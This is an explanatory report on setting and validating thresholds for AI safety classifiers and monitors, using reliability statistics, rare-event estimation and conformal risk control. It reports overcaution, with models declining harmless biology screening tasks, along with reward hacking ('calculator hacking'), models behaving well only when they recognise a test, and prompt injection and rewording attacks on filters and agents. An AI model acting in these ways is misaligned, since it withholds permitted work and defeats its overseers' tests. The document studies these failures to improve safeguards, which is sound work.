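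The public appears to want AI to be very safe. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Yet 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, which is still far more risk than an aviation standard would allow. These answers show that people would give up a lot for safety, but a regulator could not derive a target failure rate from them.

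### A threshold from the costs of errors

For a classifier that screens individual requests, a developer can derive the threshold from the costs of its mistakes, much as JCSS does for buildings. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_fn the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_fp the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Answering the request has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because blocking is a mistake only if the request was harmless. The system should block when answering is the more costly choice:

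p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If allowing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any request whose probability of harm is above 0.5. If allowing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the system should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

The filters described earlier, with thresholds between 0.25 and 0.5, would be far too lax for dangerous requests if their scores were true probabilities. A threshold of 0.25 would then imply that a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm.

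The threshold depends heavily on whose losses the formula counts. A false alarm annoys a customer, which hurts the developer directly, but most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. If the developer counts only 1% of the harm from a miss, it will treat a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 1,000 times, and set its threshold at about 9% instead of 0.1%. This makes the argument for letting a regulator choose the threshold more concrete.

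The formula is also hard to use for the worst harms. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one in a million, and hardly any developer could tell a request with that probability of causing harm from one with ten times that probability. Koessler and colleagues argue, without a formula, that the margin of safety should grow with how consequential and irreversible the harm is.

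### When harm is rare

Suppose 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 95 of them. It also blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the classifier is still worth using, because it prevents harm equal to 95,000 false alarms and causes only 10,000. But if only 1 in 10 million requests were harmful, it would catch about one harmful request and still block 10,000 harmless ones, doing more harm than it prevented. The break-even point is about one harmful request in a million. The same threshold can therefore be worth using against a common kind of misuse but not against a very rare one.

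A classifier's score can also overstate the chance that a request is harmful, because developers often train classifiers on a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples are harmful. The classifier then gives a score of 0.5 to a request whose wording is equally typical of harmful and harmless requests. In real traffic, the chance that such a request is harmful is still only 1 in 100,000. For that chance to reach 1 in 1,000, the wording has to be about 100 times as typical of harmful requests as of harmless ones, and the classifier would score that request at about 0.99.

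So a developer who wants to block at a true probability of 0.1% should set this classifier's threshold at 0.99. A threshold of 0.001 would block requests with as little as a 1 in 100 million chance of being harmful. Readers therefore can't tell how a developer weighs misses against false alarms from a published threshold unless they also know what mix of examples the classifier was trained on and how common harmful requests are in use.

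### What strict classifiers have cost

Anthropic has published data on some of the drawbacks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content. In Anthropic's automated tests of the 2025 version, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers did not increase refusals on real traffic by a statistically significant amount.

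That last result means the test couldn't distinguish the increase from chance, but even a small increase affects many people on a large service. Cunningham and colleagues put the refusal rate of the 2025 system at 0.38% of real traffic, which would be 38,000 refusals in 10 million conversations. The system also needed 23% more computing, and they write that the refusals and extra computing limited its use in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) had estimated the extra computing from the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, so the amount would differ for a service with a different mix of conversations.

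The 2026 successor needed much less additional computation, which Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1%. Much of the reduction comes from the two-stage check described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 5,000 in 10 million, and better resistance to attacks than the earlier version.

A developer can use such an improvement to reduce refusals, misses, or both. By the reasoning behind the JCSS table, at least part of it should go towards fewer misses, because the acceptable failure rate falls as added safety gets cheaper. When the consequences are moderate and the cost of added safety falls from large to normal, the acceptable rate drops from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100,000.

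An average over all traffic can also hide a heavy burden on a few users. Most people never ask about toxins, but biologists do, and the first safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured something similar by asking three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Sometimes a model declined to do the task at all:

| Model | Declined when the sequence was a toxin | Declined when it was benign |
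|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 declined harmless sequences almost six times as often as Opus 4.8. It also declined slightly more toxins, but the uncertainty ranges for the toxin figures overlap, so the extra strictness may not have stopped any more of them. A model can also decline a sequence without detecting a hazard, which leaves a laboratory that needs the sequence checked without an answer. If 1 in 1,000 sequences were a toxin, Sonnet 5 would decline about 450 harmless sequences for every toxin, and Opus 4.8 about 86.

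## What can testing prove when the failure distribution is unknown?

To check whether a system meets its target failure rate, a developer can run n independent tests, drawn in the same way as real requests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a developer who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, without knowing how the failures are distributed.

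Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A chatbot developer can run that many, but at a billion requests a day, a rate just under one in a million means almost 1,000 failures a day. Testing against the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

The bound also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the grading program catches only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. The tests must be independent too, because a million prompts written from 100 templates may give the developer little more information than 100 prompts would.

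### Why software is hard to certify

In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

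Some engineers hoped to shorten this by recording how the failure rate fell with each bug they fixed and then extending the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

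They found that testing is feasible for a system that receives inputs slowly but can process them quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. Language models have a similar advantage, because a developer can run many conversations at once. The 3 billion test requests needed for a target of one failure in a billion are only three days' traffic for a service that handles a billion requests a day, so the test is expensive but possible. The developer would also have to judge 3 billion answers and repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

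Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor updates a prior belief about the failure rate as evidence comes in. An assessor who starts with almost no prior belief and sees t hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another t hours without one. Such an assessor needs to see a billion failure-free hours before claiming a median of a billion hours to failure. Anyone who claims a million hours after testing for a thousand must essentially have believed the million-hour figure before the test.

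A company's good record does little to justify such a belief. If its last ten systems were all reliable enough, an assessor who again starts with no prior belief would put the chance that the next one is reliable enough at (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. Even this figure assumes that the next system resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

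They also explain why safety margins work less well for software than for bridges. A beam that survives a test at 150% of its expected load will normally survive any smaller load. Software usually fails on particular combinations of inputs, rather than because some measurable stress is too high. For example, a chatbot that refuses a hundred blunt requests for a dangerous recipe may still answer a mild one.

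Adding a second system helps less than it would if the two failed independently, because some inputs are hard for any system. Suppose two filters each miss 9% of the hardest 1% of harmful requests and 1 in 10,000 of the rest, or about 1 in 1,000 overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both filters miss about 1 in 12,000 harmful requests, compared with 1 in a million if their misses were independent overall. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs showed this kind of dependence in experiments.

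For conventional software, engineers can make up for limited testing by understanding the design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this infeasible for machine learning because its inner workings are opaque. They recommend placing simpler systems around the AI to guard against its failures, so that less depends on the AI. This makes sense where a simple system can recognise the danger, as when a speed limiter overrides a self-driving car. It is harder to do for a chatbot, because the guard has to understand language too.

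### What a known distribution is worth

Instead of counting failures, a developer can measure the predictor's errors and leave a margin several standard deviations wide. If the developer knows only the mean and standard deviation of the errors, the best general guarantee is Cantelli's inequality: the chance that an error exceeds the mean by at least k standard deviations is at most 1 / (1 + k²). The table compares the margin this bound requires with the margin needed if the errors are normally distributed.

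| Target failure rate | Standard deviations needed, normal | Standard deviations needed, any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 in 740 | 3.0 | 27 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 | 316 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1,000 |

For the chatbot with a standard deviation of 0.05, a target of one in a million requires a margin of 0.24 under a normal distribution and 50 (1,000 standard deviations) under Cantelli's inequality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming that the distribution has a single peak reduces the Cantelli margin only to about 667 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference between the normal and Cantelli margins comes from the normal distribution's assumption about the tail, which also made failure probabilities for buildings so uncertain.

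The distributions that make the bound from Cantelli's inequality so high resemble the errors of a plausible kind of classifier. In the first example, the scoring model with a blind spot rated 1% of outputs just over the limit as harmless. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 0.05, the same as those of the best model with normal errors, but it lets through far more outputs that are just over the limit. With a margin of three standard deviations, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that no more than 1 in 10 of these outputs will pass, which is true of both models.

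Aircraft engineers set the design strength of materials with a less wasteful method that also avoids assuming a distribution. They test random samples and use the strength of the weakest as a lower bound, called a tolerance bound. The chance that 29 samples all come from the strongest 90% of pieces is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%, so the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of all pieces are stronger than the weakest of the 29. To be equally confident about 99% of pieces, they need 299 samples, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If they knew that strengths followed a normal distribution, 30 samples would be enough, and the bound would lie about 3.1 sample standard deviations below the sample mean.

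An AI developer could do the same with a predictor's errors by collecting 299 outputs whose true harm is just over the limit and finding the largest underestimate. If this were 0.22, the developer could block at 0.28 and be 95% confident that at most 1% of such outputs would get through. With the blind-spot model, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 299 would be scored as harmless. The largest underestimate would then be 0.5, and the developer would learn that no usable margin gives the 99% bound.

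To bound the failure rate at one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million labelled outputs close to the limit, by the same calculation as the 3/n bound. Conformal methods, covered in the next section, also rely on ranking observed errors.

### Adding a partial prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini's assessor needs a complete prior belief, with a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues developed for safety-critical software, requires much less. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure from some unsafe state is below 0.001. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement. The method updates all of them on the test results and reports the one that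 gives the least support to the safety claim.

Suppose the assessor holds this belief about a system's failure rate per test and wants to claim a rate below 0.01. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.001 and the other 10% just above 0.01. After n tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

This reaches 95% confidence after 83 tests, whereas an assessor with no prior belief would need 299. Similarly, starting with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10 million would cut the tests needed for a claim of one in a million from 3 million to about 830,000.

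But if the assessor wants to claim a rate below 0.001, and their 90% prior confidence was already in that same bound, testing can't increase the confidence they are guaranteed. The least favourable prior then puts 90% of the probability at 0.001 and 10% barely above it. The system would pass tests almost equally often at either rate, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many tests it passes. To gain from testing, the assessor must start with some confidence in a rate lower than the one they want to claim.

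*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls such priors "degenerate". Hardly anyone believes that a failure rate must be one of two exact values. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the result moves towards that of ordinary Bayesian inference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts the method to tests that may not be independent.

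The main difficulty for AI is justifying the 90%. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the partial belief has to be justified by evidence from before the operational tests. For conventional software, that evidence might be a record of similar products or a detailed analysis of the code. AI developers have short records and models that change a great deal between versions, and they cannot yet explain most of what happens inside a model.

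### Making rare failures common

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to test more heavily where failures are most likely and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a phrase that makes a model fail appears in one in a million ordinary prompts. A tester can write prompts in which it appears once in 100 and count each failure it causes as 1/10,000 of a failure.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small model, with up to four layers, would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used about 4 billion runs per model and type of prompt to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only about 65,000 runs.

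Importance sampling was the most accurate method. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extending it into the tail, which doesn't require finding an input that triggers the behaviour. This was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling. Each behaviour they studied was a single output token, whereas the failures that worry developers usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

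Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton scored the methods using information a developer wouldn't have. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. To score these zeros, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

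Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later applied importance sampling to full answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered the internal activations of five open models to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results to estimate how often the original models would give such answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

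Angell and colleagues also show that one safe answer to a question is weak evidence that a model will keep answering it safely. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once with its most likely words. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful reply. Rewording a question had an even larger effect. They estimated that another model, Phi-4, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

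A failure rate means little without a description of the prompts it applies to. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. They used as few as 200 evaluations by splitting a rare event into stages, so that a one-in-a-million event becomes, for example, six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each. But they generated the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

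### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Software usually lacks a measure of stress, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantity that resembles one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The chance of the harmful answer, called the query's elicitation probability, indicates how close the query comes to causing a failure, even if none has occurred.

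They estimate this probability p for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line to these points and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions.

Suppose the worst query in 100 typically scores −2.5 and the worst in 1,000 scores −2.0. The line then rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries.

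| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its chance of causing a failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 1 in 195,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 1 in 1,600 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1 in 88 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer that tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures. But the forecast is that a service with 100,000 queries will get one that fails about 7% of the time.

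Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other 28% must have been very far off. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

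The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the method fails when the test set lacks a rare but dangerous kind of query. In one experiment, users try to get a model to reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts are optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, and a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low.

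Schwarzer and Niekum found something similar with real prompts. They took user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. However, an early run had no constraint to stop leaks from becoming more likely, and the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50% even as the forecasts improved. They also reject treating a forecast that tends to be too high as a reliable margin, because the excess varies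 with the model and the size of the test. They suggest making the forecast accurate and then adding a margin deliberately.

OpenAI has compared similar forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model and replaced its last reply with one from the new model. They used the rate of bad replies as a forecast for the new model, without extrapolating to rarer events. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

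The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, although it was more accurate where rates had changed by at least half.

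A developer can use errors like these to size a margin on a failure rate. If its forecasts have been too low by up to a factor of 21 and it can tolerate one failure in 1,000, it should release a model only if the forecast is below 1 in 21,000. This margin covers only behaviour common enough to show up in the simulation. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, so a failure that occurs once in a million replies could easily go undetected.

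### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Williams and colleagues write that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and then behave differently. If a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 10% provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The 3/n bound then becomes 30/n, so 3 million clean tests support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million. If the model recognises every test, the tests support no claim. The developer rarely knows how many of the tests the model recognises.

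If the model is careful whenever it recognises a test, a wider margin doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would be sizing it from errors the model made while being careful. Extrapolation fails for the same reason. Even the ten highest scores may be low, and a line fitted through them gives no information about how the model acts the rest of the time.

Passing tests can slightly raise the probability of the worst explanation for good results, which is that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose a developer initially puts this probability at 1%. If such a model recognises every test, it will pass them all, while an ordinary model might have a 50% chance of doing so. After a perfect result, the probability that the model is deceptive rises to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2%.

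Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real conversations. In Williams and colleagues' study, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Replayed conversations therefore provide good evidence about the kinds of misbehaviour that occur in ordinary chats. But they seldom include situations in which a failure would be catastrophic, and if testers write such situations themselves, models may again recognise the test.

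Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs broad enough to include anything the model could meet in use. This would mean estimating extremely small probabilities. Searching for an input that triggers the behaviour may also be infeasible. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. A model that misbehaved only after a trigger like that would pass any practical number of tests, so they hope to estimate such risks from the model's internal activations instead.

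## Can calibration data set a threshold without a known distribution?

A developer with enough labelled examples of harm can choose a blocking threshold that keeps the average miss rate below a target, without knowing how the predictor's errors are distributed. The developer ranks the examples by the predictor's score and sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. This works only if future harmful cases resemble the examples.

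The idea comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses, that is large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the method to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes stricter.

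### From labelled examples to a threshold

For a harm classifier, conformal risk control has four steps:

1. Collect n harmful examples that the classifier was not trained on.
2. For each possible threshold, give every example a loss: 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 if it blocks it. The largest possible loss, B, is therefore 1.
3. Average the losses at each threshold. This average is R̂.
4. Choose the least strict threshold that satisfies the condition below, where α is the permitted average loss.

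n/(n+1) × R̂ + B/(n+1) ≤ α

The term B/(n+1) adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss, to allow for the unseen next case. If the classifier misses m of the n examples, the left side is (m + 1)/(n + 1).

With 999 harmful examples and a permitted miss rate of 1%, the classifier may miss at most 9, because (m + 1)/1,000 must be at most 0.01, where m is the number missed. With a permitted rate of 0.1%, it may miss none. With a permitted rate of 0.05%, the developer would have to block everything, because (m + 1)/1,000 is 0.1% even when the classifier misses none.

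This works because the next harmful case is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 scores. If the developer blocks at the tenth-lowest of the 999 scores, the next case has a 10 in 1,000 chance of scoring below it, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The method gives very different margins for the three scoring models from the first example when it is applied to outputs whose true harm is barely above 0.5. For a 1% miss rate, the model with a standard deviation of 0.05 gets a threshold of about 0.38, a margin of 0.12. The model with a standard deviation of 0.15 gets a margin of about 0.35. The third model will score about ten of the 999 examples as harmless. If it scores ten or more that way, the threshold drops to zero and the system blocks everything.

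In general, the smallest miss rate the method can guarantee with n harmful examples is 1/(n + 1), so a target of one miss in a million requires at least 999,999 examples.

### One threshold or an average over many

In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed the system to miss 10% of the polyp pixels. They repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

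*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over the choice of calibration examples as well as over future cases, but a developer calibrates once and deploys one threshold. With 999 examples and 9 permitted misses, the true miss rate will be above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets, and above 1.6% for about 1 in 20.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee. The developer chooses a permitted miss rate α and a chance δ of being wrong, such as 5%. Starting with the strictest threshold, the developer calculates the probability of seeing so few misses in the calibration set if the true miss rate were α. If that probability is at most δ, the threshold passes and the developer tries the next one, stopping at the first that fails. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free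 Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee can fail only if the calibration set is bad, which happens at most δ of the time.

The table shows how many of 999 harmful examples the classifier may miss under each method.

| Permitted miss rate | Conformal risk control (on average) | Learn then Test (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3% | 2 | 0 |
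| 0.1% | 0 | Impossible with 999 examples |

Learn then Test is the better choice for severe harm. Once a company has released a dangerous recipe, it doesn't help that other calibration sets would have given a stricter threshold. The average guarantee is good enough for minor harms, such as rude replies, especially if the developer recalibrates often and the errors cancel out. The extra confidence from Learn then Test requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. With zero misses, Learn then Test reduces to the 3/n rule for failure-free tests.

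Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. A filter that only blocks things meets this condition, since lowering its threshold can't add a miss. An agent that takes a different action when its first choice is ruled out may not meet it, because the replacement could be worse. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) covers such agents, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those where one extra example hardly changes the result. Learn then Test doesn't need the condition because it tests each setting separately, but it needs independent examples drawn from the same distribution as future cases.

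Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, applied Learn then Test to a monitor in which a low-compute probe of a model's internal activations scores every input and passes some to a larger model. When they allowed up to 35% of inputs to go to the larger model, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with an earlier method that passed on the inputs the probe was least certain about. In these experiments, the 90% guarantee covered the number of calls to the larger model, not the number of errors. The same method can guarantee an error rate instead, but it may then find no acceptable setting. They had only about 555 examples for the statistical test across four datasets. Even with no errors, the lowest error rate they could have guaranteed with 90% confidence is about 0.4%.

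### What an overall rate can hide

A low overall miss rate can hide a high one for the most dangerous cases. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied agents that send emails or make payments, and attackers who hide instructions in the text the agents read. Changing the account number on a payment does more damage than changing the wording of an email. Fields that determine where something goes, such as recipients and account numbers, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields allows up to about 8% of these destination fields to be corrupted. In one benchmark, a single limit of 10% produced an overall violation rate of 2.9%, but every attacked recipient or account field got through.

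They therefore calibrated a separate threshold for each type of field, so sample size again limited what they could guarantee. For recipients and accounts they had 145 to 531 calibration examples per model, enough to guarantee rates of 0.2% to 0.7%. For passwords and other credentials they had at most 22, and the smallest rate they could guarantee averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields, which gives a guarantee for the pool but only a much weaker one for credentials.

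More data of the same kind doesn't help if the developer keeps a single threshold. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses conformal methods to detect attacks on computer networks. Coverage, the share of cases in which the predicted set contains the right label, was close to its target overall but only 48% to 60% for some rare attacks. Enlarging the calibration set didn't fix this, but separate thresholds can.

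A developer could instead keep one threshold and give worse harms a larger loss. But if the worst harm counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, B is 100, and with 999 examples the term B/(n+1) alone is 0.1. Proving an average loss below 0.001 would take about 100,000 examples.

### When future cases differ from the examples

All of this requires calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any particular sequence. Without exchangeability, the next harmful case is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Harmful examples written by a company's own testers may well differ from what real attackers send.

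*ConformalGuard* (2026), on filters for phishing emails, shows that if the calibration and future distributions differ by ε, the error rate can rise by at most ε. Here ε is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions assign to any event. For a harm filter with a 1% target, if 5% of harmful requests take a new form that the filter always misses, the miss rate rises to about 6%. At stricter targets, the shift affects the miss rate far more than the calibration does. With a target of 0.1%, a new form that makes up 1% of harmful requests can raise the miss rate to about 1.1%.

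A developer who knows how the mix of cases has changed can correct for it by weighting the calibration examples. Suppose that 99 of the 999 examples, or about 10%, are requests in code, and that in use the share has grown to 40%. Each coded example gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each plain one 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The weights add up to 996, and if the next request is coded, its weight brings the total to 1,000. For a 1% miss rate, the weights of the missed examples plus the next request's 4 can total at most 10, which is 1% of 1,000. That leaves 6 for the missed examples, so the classifier can miss, for example, one coded and three plain ones (4 + 3 × 2/3 = 6).

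The weighted method still needs accurate weights, which developers can estimate from unlabelled requests. It also assumes that only the mix of requests has changed, so a request with a given wording is as likely to be harmful as before. If the calibration set contains no coded requests, weighting cannot account for them.

Adaptive methods don't require the developer to know what has changed. They make the threshold stricter after each miss and slightly more lenient after each success. With a 1% target, the threshold might drop by 0.0099 whenever the filter misses a harmful request and rise by 0.0001 whenever it catches one. The threshold then stays level over time only if the filter misses one in 100 harmful requests.

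Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared fixed and adaptive thresholds on language models that answer questions or extract names from text, and withhold low-confidence answers. In the main run, without any shift in the data, the most powerful of three statistical tests certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target, and none of the 80 exceeded its permitted error rate on new data. When the data drifted gradually, a fixed threshold exceeded the permitted rate in 15 of 25 cases and an adaptive one in only 1. But when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and switched to another, both exceeded it in 14 of 16 cases.

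The adaptive method failed there because the task had become too hard. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions, and the target was a 10% error rate among released answers. If a model is wrong 40% of the time, the method must withhold at least a third of the answers even with a perfect confidence score, because (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33. At 84%, the minimum is 82%. A monitor that received feedback on every answer, including the withheld ones, met the target in all 16 cases by withholding answers whenever it couldn't certify them. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee meeting the target under arbitrary shifts if it receives feedback only on the answers it releases and continues to release some.

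### Feedback, attackers and updates

Safety filters get little feedback on the requests they let through. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, sent a random sample of about 5% of prompts for labelling and used only those labels to adjust the threshold. They tested this on a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe and 13 harmful categories. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. The conformal method compensated by returning several categories. At one setting it returned about three per prompt on average, and the correct one was among them 72% of the time, counting every prompt sent for labelling as a failure.

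The proven guarantee was much weaker than this result. With about 6,400 prompts, the formula guarantees only about 48% coverage at that setting. Raising the guarantee to within one percentage point of the chosen 75% would require about 130 million prompts.

Their guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the classifier and the method, but not against one who chooses each prompt after seeing the result of the last, as real attackers do. If each rewording of a request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 has a 63% chance of success. The rewording that works is also not a typical harmful request, since the attacker selected it for getting past the filter. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack on the conformal guarantee itself, which exploits social conformity to shift the data away from the calibration set.

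A developer can account for some changes to the inputs during calibration. An extension of conformal risk control does this by using each example's loss under the worst of a defined set of changes. For example, with 999 harmful requests, 25 rewordings of each, and a 1% target, the threshold may let through one or more rewordings of at most 9 requests. This protects only against the kinds of rewording the developer thought of.

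Separate thresholds held up well against attacks that Rahman and colleagues had not used for calibration. In eight tests with new attacks or models, a single conformal threshold stayed within a 2% limit 57.5% of the time, while separate thresholds always did, with or without the conformal correction. This suggests that most of the improvement came from separating the fields. The experiments used recordings of agents instead of live ones, and their results carry no guarantee.

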